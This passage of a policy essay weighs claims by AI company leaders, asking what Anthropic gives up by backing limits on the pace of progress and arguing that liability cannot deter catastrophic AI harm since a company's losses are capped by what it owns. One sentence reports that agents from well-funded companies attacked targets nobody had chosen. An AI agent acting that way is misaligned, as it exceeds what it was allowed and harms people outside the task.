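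The request for agreed limits on the pace of progress is different because such limits could save all the leading companies money, and Anthropic has given up nothing here. A commentary on Amodei's essay quotes Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by a single company would merely "change who the front-runner is", and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone. In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points". The official should ask him for the dates and amounts. She should also ask him to name a rate of progress, and then ask start-ups, customers and antitrust lawyers what effects that limit would have.

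His call for agreements with China has no obvious commercial motive, although he pairs it with continued controls on chip exports, which hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Diplomats and intelligence agencies know more than he does about whether China would keep to an agreement. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that officials thought at least that much cooperation was possible.

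### Zuckerberg's reassurance

Zuckerberg's post from the same month deserves the same treatment. He argued that companies already have enough reason to be careful, and his factual claim is that a company whose model causes harm faces "significant liability". If legislators believe this, Meta would escape new duties. Courts and insurers could check the claim, and they would probably confirm it for ordinary accidents.

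Liability looks doubtful as a safeguard against catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company's is at most $1 billion, so fear of lawsuits would not persuade it to spend more than $1 billion on prevention. Nolan reports that Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

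Zuckerberg also predicts that no lab will go faster than safe training allows. Agents from well-funded companies have attacked targets nobody had chosen, which is what we would expect to see if he were wrong. He could reply that the damage was slight and that companies would be more careful where the stakes were higher. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it without the kind of access he thinks unnecessary.

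Meta's chief executive asks governments to leave safety to the companies, and he has given up nothing to make that request. If Meta supported compulsory insurance for frontier developers, or a law that made them pay when strangers misuse their open-weight models, officials would have a much better reason to believe that he trusts liability to make companies act safely.
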